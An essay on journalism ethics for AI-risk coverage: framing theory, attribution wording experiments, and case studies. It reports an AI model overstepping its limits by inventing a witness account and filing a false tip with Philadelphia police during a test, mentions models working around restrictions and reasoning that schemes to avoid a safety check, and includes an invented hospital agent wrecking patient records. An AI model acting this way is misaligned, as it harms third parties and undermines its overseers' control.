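# Should writing about AI risk name those responsible and call for AI development to stop?

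## The choices a writer faces and the norms that govern them

AI-risk writing is news, analysis, opinion, books and film for the public about harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or may cause, up to human extinction. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its writers and editors must decide whether to say who is causing the danger, whether to present the future as settled or open, and whether to recommend that companies or governments stop, slow or regulate AI development. They disagree about all three. A writer who names executives and calls for a halt may think the evidence supports both choices, while a colleague thinks the article is campaigning rather than reporting. Most of the relevant rules and theories come from journalism and communication research, and most predate the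 current AI industry.

### One event told three ways

An invented case helps to separate the decisions. A hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer system with little supervision, to find and merge duplicate patient records. One night the agent merges the files of about 3,000 patients who have similar names but are different people. A nurse notices the next morning that an allergy has vanished from a chart, and the hospital cancels two days of operations while technicians restore a backup. Three reporters with the same facts might open like this:

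> As AI software takes over work that hospital clerks used to do, failures like this week's loss of 3,000 patient files are becoming part of medical life.

> The hospital's executives let an AI agent change live patient records against their database manager's advice. The vendor had removed a confirmation step to make the product faster. This week the agent scrambled 3,000 files.

> This week an AI agent scrambled 3,000 patient files, and nobody at the hospital noticed until morning. Companies are building systems they cannot control, and governments should halt development of more powerful ones.

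The differences involve three questions that people often confuse: who caused a failure, whether it could have gone differently, and what should be done. Each needs its own evidence. A reporter can establish who caused the failure from contracts, system logs, emails and interviews. Judging whether it could have gone differently requires comparison, for instance with hospitals that run the same agent but make a clerk approve each merge. Showing that one hospital could have avoided its failure does not show that anyone can change the course of AI development as a whole. What should be done depends on the drawbacks and feasibility of each option and on the writer's values. A writer who proposes halting AI development everywhere needs much more evidence than one failure at one hospital, and would have to show at least that such failures grow worse as models improve, that narrower rules would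 not prevent them, and that a halt would work.

People on every side of the debate make mistakes when they confuse the questions. A reader who learns that the vendor removed a safety step may assume the reporter wants the whole industry shut down. An editor who opposes a halt may cut the passage about the vendor because it seems to help people who want one.

### Entman's account of framing

Robert Entman, in *Framing* (1993), gave communication researchers a vocabulary for what the three reporters are doing. To frame an event, on his definition, is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) so as to promote a particular reading. A frame can have four functions:

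- It defines a problem, by setting out what some agent is doing and with what costs and benefits.
- It diagnoses the cause.
- It makes a moral judgment of the agent and the effects.
- It suggests a remedy and predicts what the remedy would achieve.

Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

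Applied to the hospital, the scheme gives this:

| Function | "The age of AI" | "The executives let an AI agent" | "Governments should halt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Errors that come with new technology | Patient records at risk from an unsafe set-up | Companies building systems beyond their control |
| Cause | The spread of software | The hospital's executives and the vendor | AI companies in general |
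| Judgment | None | Implied: they ignored advice and cut a corner | Implied: reckless |
| Remedy | None | None | A halt to development |

Naming an actor is part of diagnosing a problem, while calling for a halt is a remedy. Entman notes that a frame need not include all four functions, so a writer can do either without the other. The opening about the executives names the people who made the decisions but recommends nothing; its author might favour stricter procurement rules, a better vendor, or no change at all. Conversely, an editorial could argue that competition pushes every AI company to release products early, that no single firm is therefore much to blame, and that only a general halt would help. The table has no separate row for "Could it go otherwise?", but anyone who recommends a treatment, the function in the last row, assumes that the problem can be changed.

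Entman argues that on most political matters people are not informed or attentive enough to supply a cause or remedy that a text leaves out. Resolve Philly (2022), a journalism organisation in Philadelphia, turned the four functions into a checklist for newsrooms. Editors ask whether a story obscures who is accountable by failing to mention the cause, and whether it presents a problem without any potential or available solution. The opening about the age of AI fails both tests, and the opening about the executives fails one. A story can pass the second test without endorsing a remedy by reporting several and who proposes them.

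Entman relies on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show the power of framing. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme would save 200 for certain and the second offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. When the researchers described the same programmes by deaths (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), only 22% chose the certain one. The experiment isolates the effect of wording because the numbers are identical, whereas the three hospital openings also differ in their facts. The result therefore shows that presentation can change a choice, but not how much a news story influences its readers. Entman adds that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence its audience.

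Entman's other case concerns remedies that reporters never mention. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for options such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Reporters gave both sides of a choice between war now and sanctions now with war probably later. Negotiation was not newsworthy by conventional standards, so few people heard the case for it and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it. Entman concludes that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still pass on one dominant frame, often set by whoever is best at managing the press. Scattering a few opposing facts through an article does not correct this. He wanted reporters to make two or more interpretations equally easy for an inattentive reader to find.

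### The professional norms

Zamith, in *Professional Codes of Ethics*, considers the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) code the most influential in America. Under its four principles, journalists should find and publish the truth, minimize harm, stay independent, and answer openly for their work. Members approved the code's first revision in 12 years in October 2026, with 93% in favour, and kept all four principles (SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter, *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges*, 2026). The code is voluntary, whereas British broadcasters must follow the regulator Ofcom's rules on accuracy and impartiality, which rest on an act of Parliament. A BBC producer can therefore have much less freedom than an American newsletter writer covering the same hospital.

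Accuracy comes first in nearly every set of rules. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), in force until its revision, journalists should verify information before releasing it and take special care not to oversimplify when promoting or summarizing a story, including in headlines. In *Standards & Values*, the news agency Reuters warns its staff against words that exaggerate, such as a "flood" of immigrants when the number of people may be fairly small. "Rogue AI" exaggerates in the same way when the hospital's agent did what its permissions allowed. Accurate reporting was also what the largest share of Americans said their news providers definitely should deliver, in a 2025 survey described in Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*.

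Independence means that journalists serve the public ahead of advertisers, donors and sources. Under the SPJ code, they should avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any they cannot avoid. Reuters forbids its staff to report on companies in which they or their immediate families hold an interest, and does not submit stories to sources for vetting. The norm applies equally to money from an AI company and money from a group that campaigns against one.

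The principle of minimizing harm applies to the decision to print a name. SPJ asks journalists to weigh the public's need for information against the harm publication may do, and to recognise that private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than those who seek power or influence. The chief executive who approved the hospital's contract has a weak claim to anonymity, but the night-shift technician who started the merge on instructions has a stronger one, even if the reporter legally obtained a log that names the technician.

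Impartiality is the norm that news reports should not take sides in public disputes. It is not among SPJ's four principles; the 2014 text mentions it only as something that gifts or political activity may compromise. Reuters goes further and tells its journalists to strive for balance and keep unattributed opinion out of news stories. The standard for British broadcasters is "due impartiality". Ofcom's *Section Five* defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the nature of the programme. Ofcom's *Drivers of perceptions of due impartiality* makes clear that the standard does not require an equal division of time. This qualification helps broadcasters avoid false balance, the error of giving two positions equal weight when the evidence for them is unequal.

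Under the watchdog norm, journalists find out and publish what powerful people and institutions have done. SPJ's 2014 text gives them a "special obligation to serve as watchdogs over public affairs and government", and a separate line about holding those with power accountable also covers private companies. In the 2026 draft, the committee kept the accountability line but replaced the one after it, "Give voice to the voiceless", with an instruction to counter the unfair marginalization of people with less power, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026). The committee's report on the draft also raised concern about the shrinking presence of watchdog outlets, the Associated Press reports in the Free Speech Center's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026).

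### Where impartiality and the watchdog role conflict

Many investigations satisfy the norms of both impartiality and the watchdog role. The reporter shows what an organisation did, asks for its reply and prints it. The norms conflict when the reply disputes the finding. Suppose the vendor says that the hospital chose the settings, and the hospital says that the vendor's salespeople recommended them. A reporter who understands impartiality as a formula prints both statements and leaves readers to judge between them. A reporter in the watchdog role reads the logs and correspondence and writes, without attributing the claim to anyone, that the vendor removed the confirmation step and that the executives knew.

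Ofcom's word "due" gives the second reporter a good defence. If the documents settle the point, reporting it as settled doesn't improperly favour anyone, whereas presenting it as open would help whoever gains from the confusion. The defence depends on the quality of the work, and a sensible test of that is Reuters' rule that journalists pursuing a story on their own initiative should try to disprove it as well as prove it.

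A newsroom that investigates AI companies every month but never investigates hospital managers has judged who deserves scrutiny, even if each article gives its subjects a fair hearing. Editors can defend that judgment on the grounds that AI companies have more power, but the companies will probably call it bias.

The watchdog norm supports finding out what the vendor did and publishing it with the vendor's name, but nothing in SPJ's 2014 text extends the norm to prescribing policy. A reporter who calls for a halt to AI development therefore needs another justification. Such justifications exist, and some journalists rely on them to take a side openly.

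### Hallin's three spheres

Reporters apply balance to some subjects and not to others. Daniel Hallin, an American media scholar, offered an explanation in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), his study of American coverage of Vietnam. He divided the journalist's world into three nested spheres. The innermost, the sphere of consensus, contains values that journalists assume everyone shares, so they feel no need to look for an opposing view. The next, the sphere of legitimate controversy, covers the disputes of parties, candidates and legislators, and here reporters practise objectivity and balance. The outermost, the sphere of deviance, contains people and opinions that the political mainstream regards as unworthy of a hearing. Journalists ignore these, or expose and condemn them.

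In the hospital story, no reporter would look for someone to defend losing patient files. Whether legislators should require human approval of an agent's changes is a normal controversy, and a reporter would quote both sides. A proposal to stop AI development could fall in either of the outer two spheres, depending on who supports it.

Hallin also saw gradations within legitimate controversy. Near the consensus, objectivity amounts to reciting official statements. Where agreement is weaker, reporters put more emphasis on balance, and where it is weaker still, they act as independent investigators who check abuses of power. If he is right, how far a reporter moves from impartiality toward the watchdog role depends partly on how much the political elite disagrees. His Vietnam evidence fits this, since coverage grew more critical as Washington divided over the war. Entman's account of the missing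 option in the Gulf fits it too.

The theory describes how journalists sort opinions but gives no reason to think that they sort them well. Elites can agree on something false, and a view that is deviant in one decade can be ordinary in the next. Leaving a proposal out also has less effect than it did when Hallin wrote, because readers may find it elsewhere. Tom Rosenstiel, author of *The Elements of Journalism* and an adviser on the SPJ revision, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the press is now less a gatekeeper than an annotator of what people have already heard.

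### News report, analysis, column and editorial

Finally, how a writer may handle the three questions depends on the kind of article. A news report states what happened and attributes opinions to the people who hold them. It can name the hospital's executives if the documents support it, and can report that a campaign group wants a halt. An analysis goes further into causes and likely consequences, and its author can draw conclusions from evidence, such as "other hospitals avoided this failure by making a clerk approve each merge". A column gives a named writer's opinion, while an editorial gives the publication's opinion, usually without a byline. Columnists and editorial writers may say that governments should halt AI development, but they must still be accurate.

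According to the Online News Association's *What is the nature of your journalism?*, outlets that practise impartial journalism often keep their editorial writers and columnists apart from the news operation. The association also describes outlets that report from a political position, with Fox News and Talking Points Memo as its American examples, and others that take no position but encourage reporters to be open about their own. Advocacy journalism, which openly argues for a cause while keeping to standards of accuracy, is compatible with SPJ's 2014 code if it follows the code's instruction to "Label advocacy and commentary."

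Labels worked better when opinion had its own page in a printed newspaper. Social media further blurs what the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026) calls an "already-fading line between news and opinion". A reader who sees the call for a halt in a screenshot, with the publication's logo but no heading, may well take it for the newsroom's finding about the hospital. An editor can reduce this risk by stating the kind of article in the headline, where it is harder to crop out.

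## Choosing who acts in the sentence: the machine, the company or a person

Even a correctly labelled news report with no opinion in it can influence what readers think caused an event, because most sentences about an event present someone or something as the one who acted. "The AI agent merged 3,000 patient files", "the hospital merged 3,000 patient files" and "a technician merged 3,000 patient files" could all describe the same event at the invented hospital, but each suggests a different culprit. Experiments show that such wording can change how much people blame someone for an accident. The evidence that it shifts blame from AI companies to AI systems is much weaker.

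### How grammar assigns an action

In an active sentence with an object, the subject is the one who acts: "The technician started the merge." The passive voice moves that person to the end ("The merge was started by the technician") or lets the writer leave them out ("The merge was started"). An editor looking for passives will catch this but may miss "An allergy vanished from a chart", an active sentence that leaves out the actor by using an intransitive verb (one without an object). Noun phrases such as "the loss of 3,000 files" also leave out the actor.

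English also lets a thing be the subject of a verb that normally needs a person, which linguists call grammatical metaphor. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, contrast "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI" with "Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors". Making a thing the subject of such a verb tends to suggest that it has will, awareness and causal power. AI companies often use this agentive wording for their systems. In 2023, for example, Google's leaders announced that their Gemini model could "understand, explain and generate" computer code. Readers don't infer that a storm had plans when they read that it flooded a cellar, but some may take the suggestion more seriously with a chatbot because it answers in the first person.

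### The candle experiments

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a short account of a restaurant fire. A diner, Mrs Smith, gets up to leave, her napkin lands on a candle, and the fire spreads to the tablecloth and the carpet. One group read that "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too", and the other that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". The first group rated her blame at 4.83 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and the second at 4.01. The first group wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 in damage, and the second $689.

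In a second study, the researchers also told 179 students how an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame. The panel's rating had the larger effect. The average payment rose from $426 when the rating was low to $974 when it was high. Students who read the "she toppled" version still asked for $153 more than the others.

The two accounts give slightly different information. "She toppled the candle" states that she did it, while "the candle toppled" allows a reader to imagine a wobbly table, so readers who blamed her more may simply have believed what they read. A third study partly addresses this objection. Nearly 600 people read about the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake's last dance move exposed Janet Jackson's breast, and many of them also watched the video. Those who read that he tore her costume gave him 38.8% of the blame, compared with 30.5% among those who read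 that the costume tore. Watching the video did not reliably change the gap.

*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two candle studies. It reproduced the original results with Americans reading in English, but with Croatian students reading in Croatian, the effect on blame was smaller and there was no effect on payment.

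These results do not support a general ban on the passive. Fausey and Boroditsky point out that they compared transitive verbs with intransitive ones, not active sentences with passive ones.

People's judgments also influence their wording. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that when people were shown an event and asked to describe it, those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to choose transitive verbs. This makes it harder to interpret a pattern that Fausey and Boroditsky found in the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913. Of the cases with the phrase "broke it", 76% ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 70% of cases with "it broke". The wording may have swayed the court, or people may have said "broke it" more often about defendants who had broken something.

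An editor can compare the wording across a newsroom's stories. If one vendor "deletes" records while records "disappear" from another vendor's system, the evidence may explain the difference, or the reporter may have decided whom to blame before collecting any.

### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

A sentence about the fire can either name Mrs Smith as the cause or leave her out. Writers on AI risk more often choose between a machine and the company behind it, and Petersen and Almor tested a similar choice. They recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and excluded 35 who did not finish or could not recall the key details, leaving 122. Each student read one of two versions of an invented story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model made by a company called Health A.I. In both versions, the model's advice includes a dangerous home cure for the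 common cold. Several people who follow it are hospitalised, one person dies, and families prepare to sue the company.

Fifty-seven students read the agentive version, in which Dr. A.I. gave advice based on "what it knew" about its users until it "made an error when it recommended" the cure. Sixty-five students read the instrument version, in which Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" advice based on the company's data, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients each were, and how much experience they themselves had with AI.

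Petersen and Almor expected agentive wording to shift responsibility from the company to the AI, especially among students with little AI experience. They report that it led less experienced students, but not more experienced ones, to hold the AI more responsible (p = 0.032 for the interaction). They also report that it led students at every level of experience to hold the company less responsible, and that this effect was stronger among the more experienced. They argue that agentive language about AI is dangerous because it can stop even experienced people from holding companies to account.

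The average ratings do not show these effects:

| Average responsibility | Agentive wording | Instrument wording |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's average rating was slightly higher with agentive wording, the opposite of the main finding. Petersen and Almor reply that averages are a poor guide here because many answers bunched at 0, 50 or 100. They used a cumulative link model, a form of regression that uses only the order of the ratings, and let the effect of wording vary with the students' AI experience. This is a reasonable way to treat such data, but it makes the finding depend entirely on the model.

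The published statistics raise a further doubt about the company result. When a model includes an interaction, the figure for wording alone is normally the estimated difference at one level of experience, and the interaction shows how that difference changes as experience rises. The figure for wording is negative and the interaction positive both for the AI's responsibility (z = −1.86 and 2.13) and for the company's (z = −2.01 and 2.42). If both models code the two versions of the story in the same way, wording should have a similar effect on blame for the company as on blame for the AI. The least experienced students would have blamed the company more after agentive wording, and only the more experienced would have blamed it less. That pattern would fit the averages, since half the students rated their experience at 10 or below, but not the claim that agentive wording leads all readers to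 blame the company less.

The two versions also differ in several ways. One has verbs of knowing and trying, while the other mentions the company more prominently and puts the harmful act in the passive. Neither has a sentence such as "Health A.I. gave patients dangerous advice". The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the company replaces the machine as the subject of the harmful act. With either wording, students held the company more responsible than the AI, perhaps partly because both versions end with a lawsuit against the company.

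### Seeing a mind in the machine

Agentive wording may matter because it leads people to see a mind in the machine. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo studied that link with data from early 2022, varying the AI's personality instead of the grammar. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about incidents such as an AI labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, but this correlation cannot show which judgment came first.

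The second study was an experiment with 163 participants. Those who read about an AI with a name, a dog and a favourite film blamed the AI more than the other participants did, but they did not blame the company any less. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 1 to 7, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. In the third study, with 101 participants and an AI called Tony who plays the guitar, Joo went back to having participants divide 100% of the blame, and the company's share fell again. This result was barely significant, with p = 0.045 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

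The company's blame thus fell only when the total was fixed, so that a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. Joo urges caution for this reason. Dividing a fixed total resembles a court dividing damages among defendants, but it is a poor model of newspaper readers, who can think worse of a machine and its maker at the same time.

### Facts about who decided

Facts about who decided what probably affect readers more than grammar does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, then rated each party separately from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average blame was 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack,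 the averages were 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI. The ratings hardly changed when the AI was even more independent and sought money for the sake of power. When the roles were reversed and a human chose to hack after an AI asked for money, the human got more blame than the AI had for the same choice, averaging 93.8.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer's security tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, and to about the same degree. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. This suggests that a reporter can describe both a system's behaviour and its developer's decisions and readers will still see both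 as causes, though they may see the user as less of one.

In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the user an average blame rating of 28.2, compared with 49.7 in the earlier group that read about a single system. A technical explanation with several components may therefore reduce the blame readers place on people in a story, even if it adds no facts about them. All these scenarios stated who had intended what, which reporters usually have to find out for themselves.

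### What style guides advise

Since 2023, the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, has advised writers not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems, on the grounds that they have no thoughts or feelings. It also advises against using gendered pronouns for them. The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law set itself a stricter rule in 2022. It would name the companies behind a product and attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology.

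Both rules date from about the time ChatGPT made AI a common news subject. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. A program sorted more than 49,000 sentences about AI by "semantic frame", a linguist's term for a type of situation and the roles in it. A sentence about a warning, for example, has a speaker and a topic, and the program recorded which role AI filled. (Entman's frames are interpretations of a whole event.) After the launch, coverage rose tenfold, AI became more closely associated with danger, and writers gave it different human qualities.

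The study by Ryazanov and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the AI agents that act on live computer systems. It also covers only sentences that mention AI explicitly, so its counts leave out sentences that blame a company without mentioning its AI.

The AP advice concerns human characteristics, so an AI system can still be the subject of a verb. "Merged", "deleted" and "submitted" describe events that a log can confirm, while "wanted", "knew" and "panicked" describe a mind. "Lied" is harder because it implies that the speaker knew the truth and meant to deceive. A reporter without evidence for that can write that the system gave a false answer. Sometimes the apparent planning is the news, as when researchers read a model's written reasoning and find a scheme for avoiding a safety check. The reporter can then write that the reasoning contained such a scheme.

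Georgetown's rule works well for a hospital that bought unsafe software. It is harder to apply when software does something that nobody asked for.

### When nobody chose the outcome

A writer who replaces "the AI" with "the company" throughout a draft to hold companies to account can make it inaccurate. For example, "the hospital merged 3,000 patients' files" sounds as though somebody at the hospital decided to combine different patients' records, when nobody did.

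The objection is weaker for some verbs than for others. When people say that an airline lost their luggage or a refinery spilled oil, nobody concludes that the directors wanted it, because "lost" and "spilled" describe accidents. "Sent", "told" and "merged" usually describe deliberate acts, so using them with a company as the subject can imply that the company intended the result. "The hospital lost track of 3,000 patients' allergies" is fair on the evidence, but "the hospital merged the files of 3,000 strangers" needs more explanation.

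A company still has some responsibility for an unpredictable system it makes. It may not choose a particular output, but it chooses when to release the system, what the system can access and how closely to monitor it. If reporters can document those decisions, they can make the company the subject of the sentence. Writing that a company "let" something happen implies that it could have prevented it, and writing that it "failed to" prevent it implies that it should have. How to divide responsibility among engineers, executives, investors and regulators is a further question.

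The opposite mistake is to take a company's word that an event was unintended and ask nothing more. An unintended outcome can still be foreseeable, depending on what people knew and when.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model thought up tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from the company's account. The tip begins "I may have information regarding this case" and mentions a sighting of "someone matching the description", although the webpage did not describe the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or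 submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic learned of the tip on September 28, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on October 8, according to Landymore. It published its report on October 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

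A reporter could write the main sentence in at least four ways:

| Sentence | What readers learn | What readers do not learn | Evidence the reporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A false murder tip was submitted to a police website." | The police received a tip, and it was false | Who or what wrote it, and why | The police record and proof that the tip was false |
| "An AI model sent police a false murder tip." | Software wrote and submitted the tip | Who ran the software, and on what instructions | A log of the test that matches the police record |
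| "Anthropic sent police a false murder tip." | The company is answerable, and perhaps meant to do it | The model composed the tip without an order to do so | Proof that the test was Anthropic's; for intent, instructions or messages that call for a false tip |
| "An Anthropic engineer let an AI model send police a false murder tip." | One person could have prevented it | The part that colleagues, managers and company procedures played | Records of who wrote and approved the instructions, and what they knew |

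The passive sentence would suit a reporter who has seen the police record but does not yet know where the tip came from. It leaves out the main news if written after Anthropic's disclosure.

Most of the coverage resembled the second sentence. The Associated Press story that ran as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) opens with an "Anthropic artificial intelligence model" submitting the tip. Using the company's name as an adjective connects it to the event but does not tell readers what the company did. Further down, the model "was tasked with" generating and performing tasks, a passive that leaves out who gave it that job. Landymore made the model sound more like a person by comparing it to "an unscrupulous prankster". The wording of the tip supports saying that the model presented itself as a witness, but it does not support attributing a motive to the model.

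No published evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic wanted to mislead the police, so the third sentence is misleading if readers take "sent" to imply a decision. The company did decide to run the test on live websites, and its instructions did not rule out using forms. It was also responsible for how quickly it responded. Based on Landymore's date for the discovery and CBS News's date for the notification, Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. "Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip" is accurate, and a machine could not be the subject of that sentence. To write "Anthropic sat on the tip for nine days", a writer would need evidence of what its staff were doing during those days.

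The fourth sentence has the least support. The published accounts do not identify who wrote the instructions, and a junior employee may have copied them from an earlier test. That employee would have the same claim to anonymity as the hospital's night-shift technician, unlike a manager who had read and dismissed a warning about forms.

The company's own wording deserves the same scrutiny as a reporter's. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". With Claude as the subject, a reader may think that the model broke a rule. Fortune quotes Anthropic as explaining that most of the incidents in its report involved Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping. It is not clear that this describes the Philadelphia case, where the instructions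 did not forbid submitting forms. They did ban submitting anything destructive, but whether that covered a false murder tip is debatable.

There is still a good reason to keep the model in the sentence. A person told to try out some websites would know not to invent a witness statement for the police, with or without a rule. That the model did so is important information about the model, and a story about the company's decisions alone would miss it. A reporter can give each its own verb:

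> Anthropic ran an automated test on live websites without barring its AI model from submitting forms. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up a witness's account and sent it to a Philadelphia police tip site.

Both sentences rest on Anthropic's account of the test, and the police record confirms the tip. Neither sentence shows whether the company should have foreseen the problem. Anthropic disclosed other incidents, from its cybersecurity evaluations, on July 30, 12 days after the tip. That disclosure does not by itself show that staff had a warning before the test, but it gives a reporter grounds to ask why they took until late September to find the tip.

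## Deciding whom to hold responsible

A reporter can safely write "Anthropic ran an automated test on live websites" because the company has described that decision. After most harms, the reporter first has to find the decisions that led to them. There are usually several, made by people in different organisations who knew different things. Even when a decision is well documented, people can still disagree about who is to blame, because companies and some of their critics hold that competition gives a single firm little choice.

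### Working back from the harm

A reporter can start with the harm and work back through the people who might have prevented it:

- The user gave the system an instruction or relied on its output.
- The deploying firm chose the system, set its permissions and decided how closely staff would check it.
- The developer built, tested and sold it.
- Executives at either company approved the plan or overruled someone who objected.
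- Investors paid for the work and may have pressed for an early release.
- Regulators may have had the power to inspect the system or forbid its use.
- Governments wrote the rules or chose not to.

At each link in the causal chain, the reporter asks who knew about the danger, who could have acted otherwise, and what document shows this. A job title is poor evidence of what a person knew. Someone who knew but had no authority to act is a witness rather than a culprit. An official who was never warned may still be at fault for not asking, but that is a weaker charge.

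At the invented hospital, a reporter could answer all three questions about the executives from one dated email. If the database manager wrote to them before the launch and proposed that a clerk approve each merge, they had a warning and an alternative. For the vendor, the reporter would need the record of the change that removed the confirmation step, and preferably the reason for it. If a regulator had no power over record-keeping software, the reporter would need to ask about legislators instead. An investor is not responsible for the merge just because they own shares in the vendor, but they might be if a board minute shows that they demanded an earlier release.

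Reporters tracing responsibility for an AI harm usually reach the user first, and some look no further. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that blaming only the user suits companies and governments. Their examples include ChatGPT's notice to check important information and Character.AI's reminder that its companions are not real people. They also argue that because public attention is limited, blaming individuals crowds out demands for new laws. They accept that some users are at fault, such as lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented. Carro and Lagnado's experiments give their argument some support, since participants blamed the user less when the story included the developer.

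When a risk has not yet caused harm, the reporter starts by looking for a decision that made harm more likely, such as releasing a model before testers had finished. The reporter also needs evidence that the alternative would have been safer.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

In November 2023, families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. The patients had belonged to Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide government-funded cover for older people. The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a program built by its subsidiary naviHealth, to cut off nursing and rehabilitation that doctors had approved. The program predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. According to Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame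 game when AI causes harm*, the company maintains that nH Predict is only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group admits that an affiliate insured Lokken, that his records show the fractures, and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies most of the other allegations.

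No court has found that the program wrongly denied anyone care. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. At that stage, an American judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling is not evidence that the allegations are true.

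The lawsuit has since produced evidence that reporters may eventually be able to use. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some or all of the documents in six of seven categories (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's Payer Issues). They include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgment (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group*, Law360). The court has not yet decided whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected members.

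The table applies the procedure to what was public by late 2026.

| Link | Admitted or documented | Alleged or unknown | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (case reviewers) | The company says that humans made the decisions | Managers disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the prediction | Reviewers' notes and personnel files |
| Deploying firm (UnitedHealthcare) | It stopped covering Lokken's care | It let predictions override doctors | Predictions set beside final decisions |
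| Developer (naviHealth) | It built the tool and also served Humana, another insurer | Whether it meant the tool to override doctors | Design papers and test results |
| Executives | Nothing about what any individual knew | They knew that most appeals succeeded | Dated briefings with recipients' names |
| Investors | The group earned about $32 billion from operations in 2023 | Whether any of them pressed for shorter stays | Board minutes |
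| Regulator (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services) | It told insurers in 2024 that an algorithm alone could not justify ending care | What it knew about nH Predict before then | Audits and complaints |
| Congress | It lets Medicare pay insurers a set amount per member | Whether members had warnings and ignored them | Hearings and official reports |

The government also played a part. In April 2022, a month before Lokken entered hospital, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed a sample of requests for care that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused, and reported that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The report was not about nH Predict, but officials knew from it that insurers were refusing care they should have covered.

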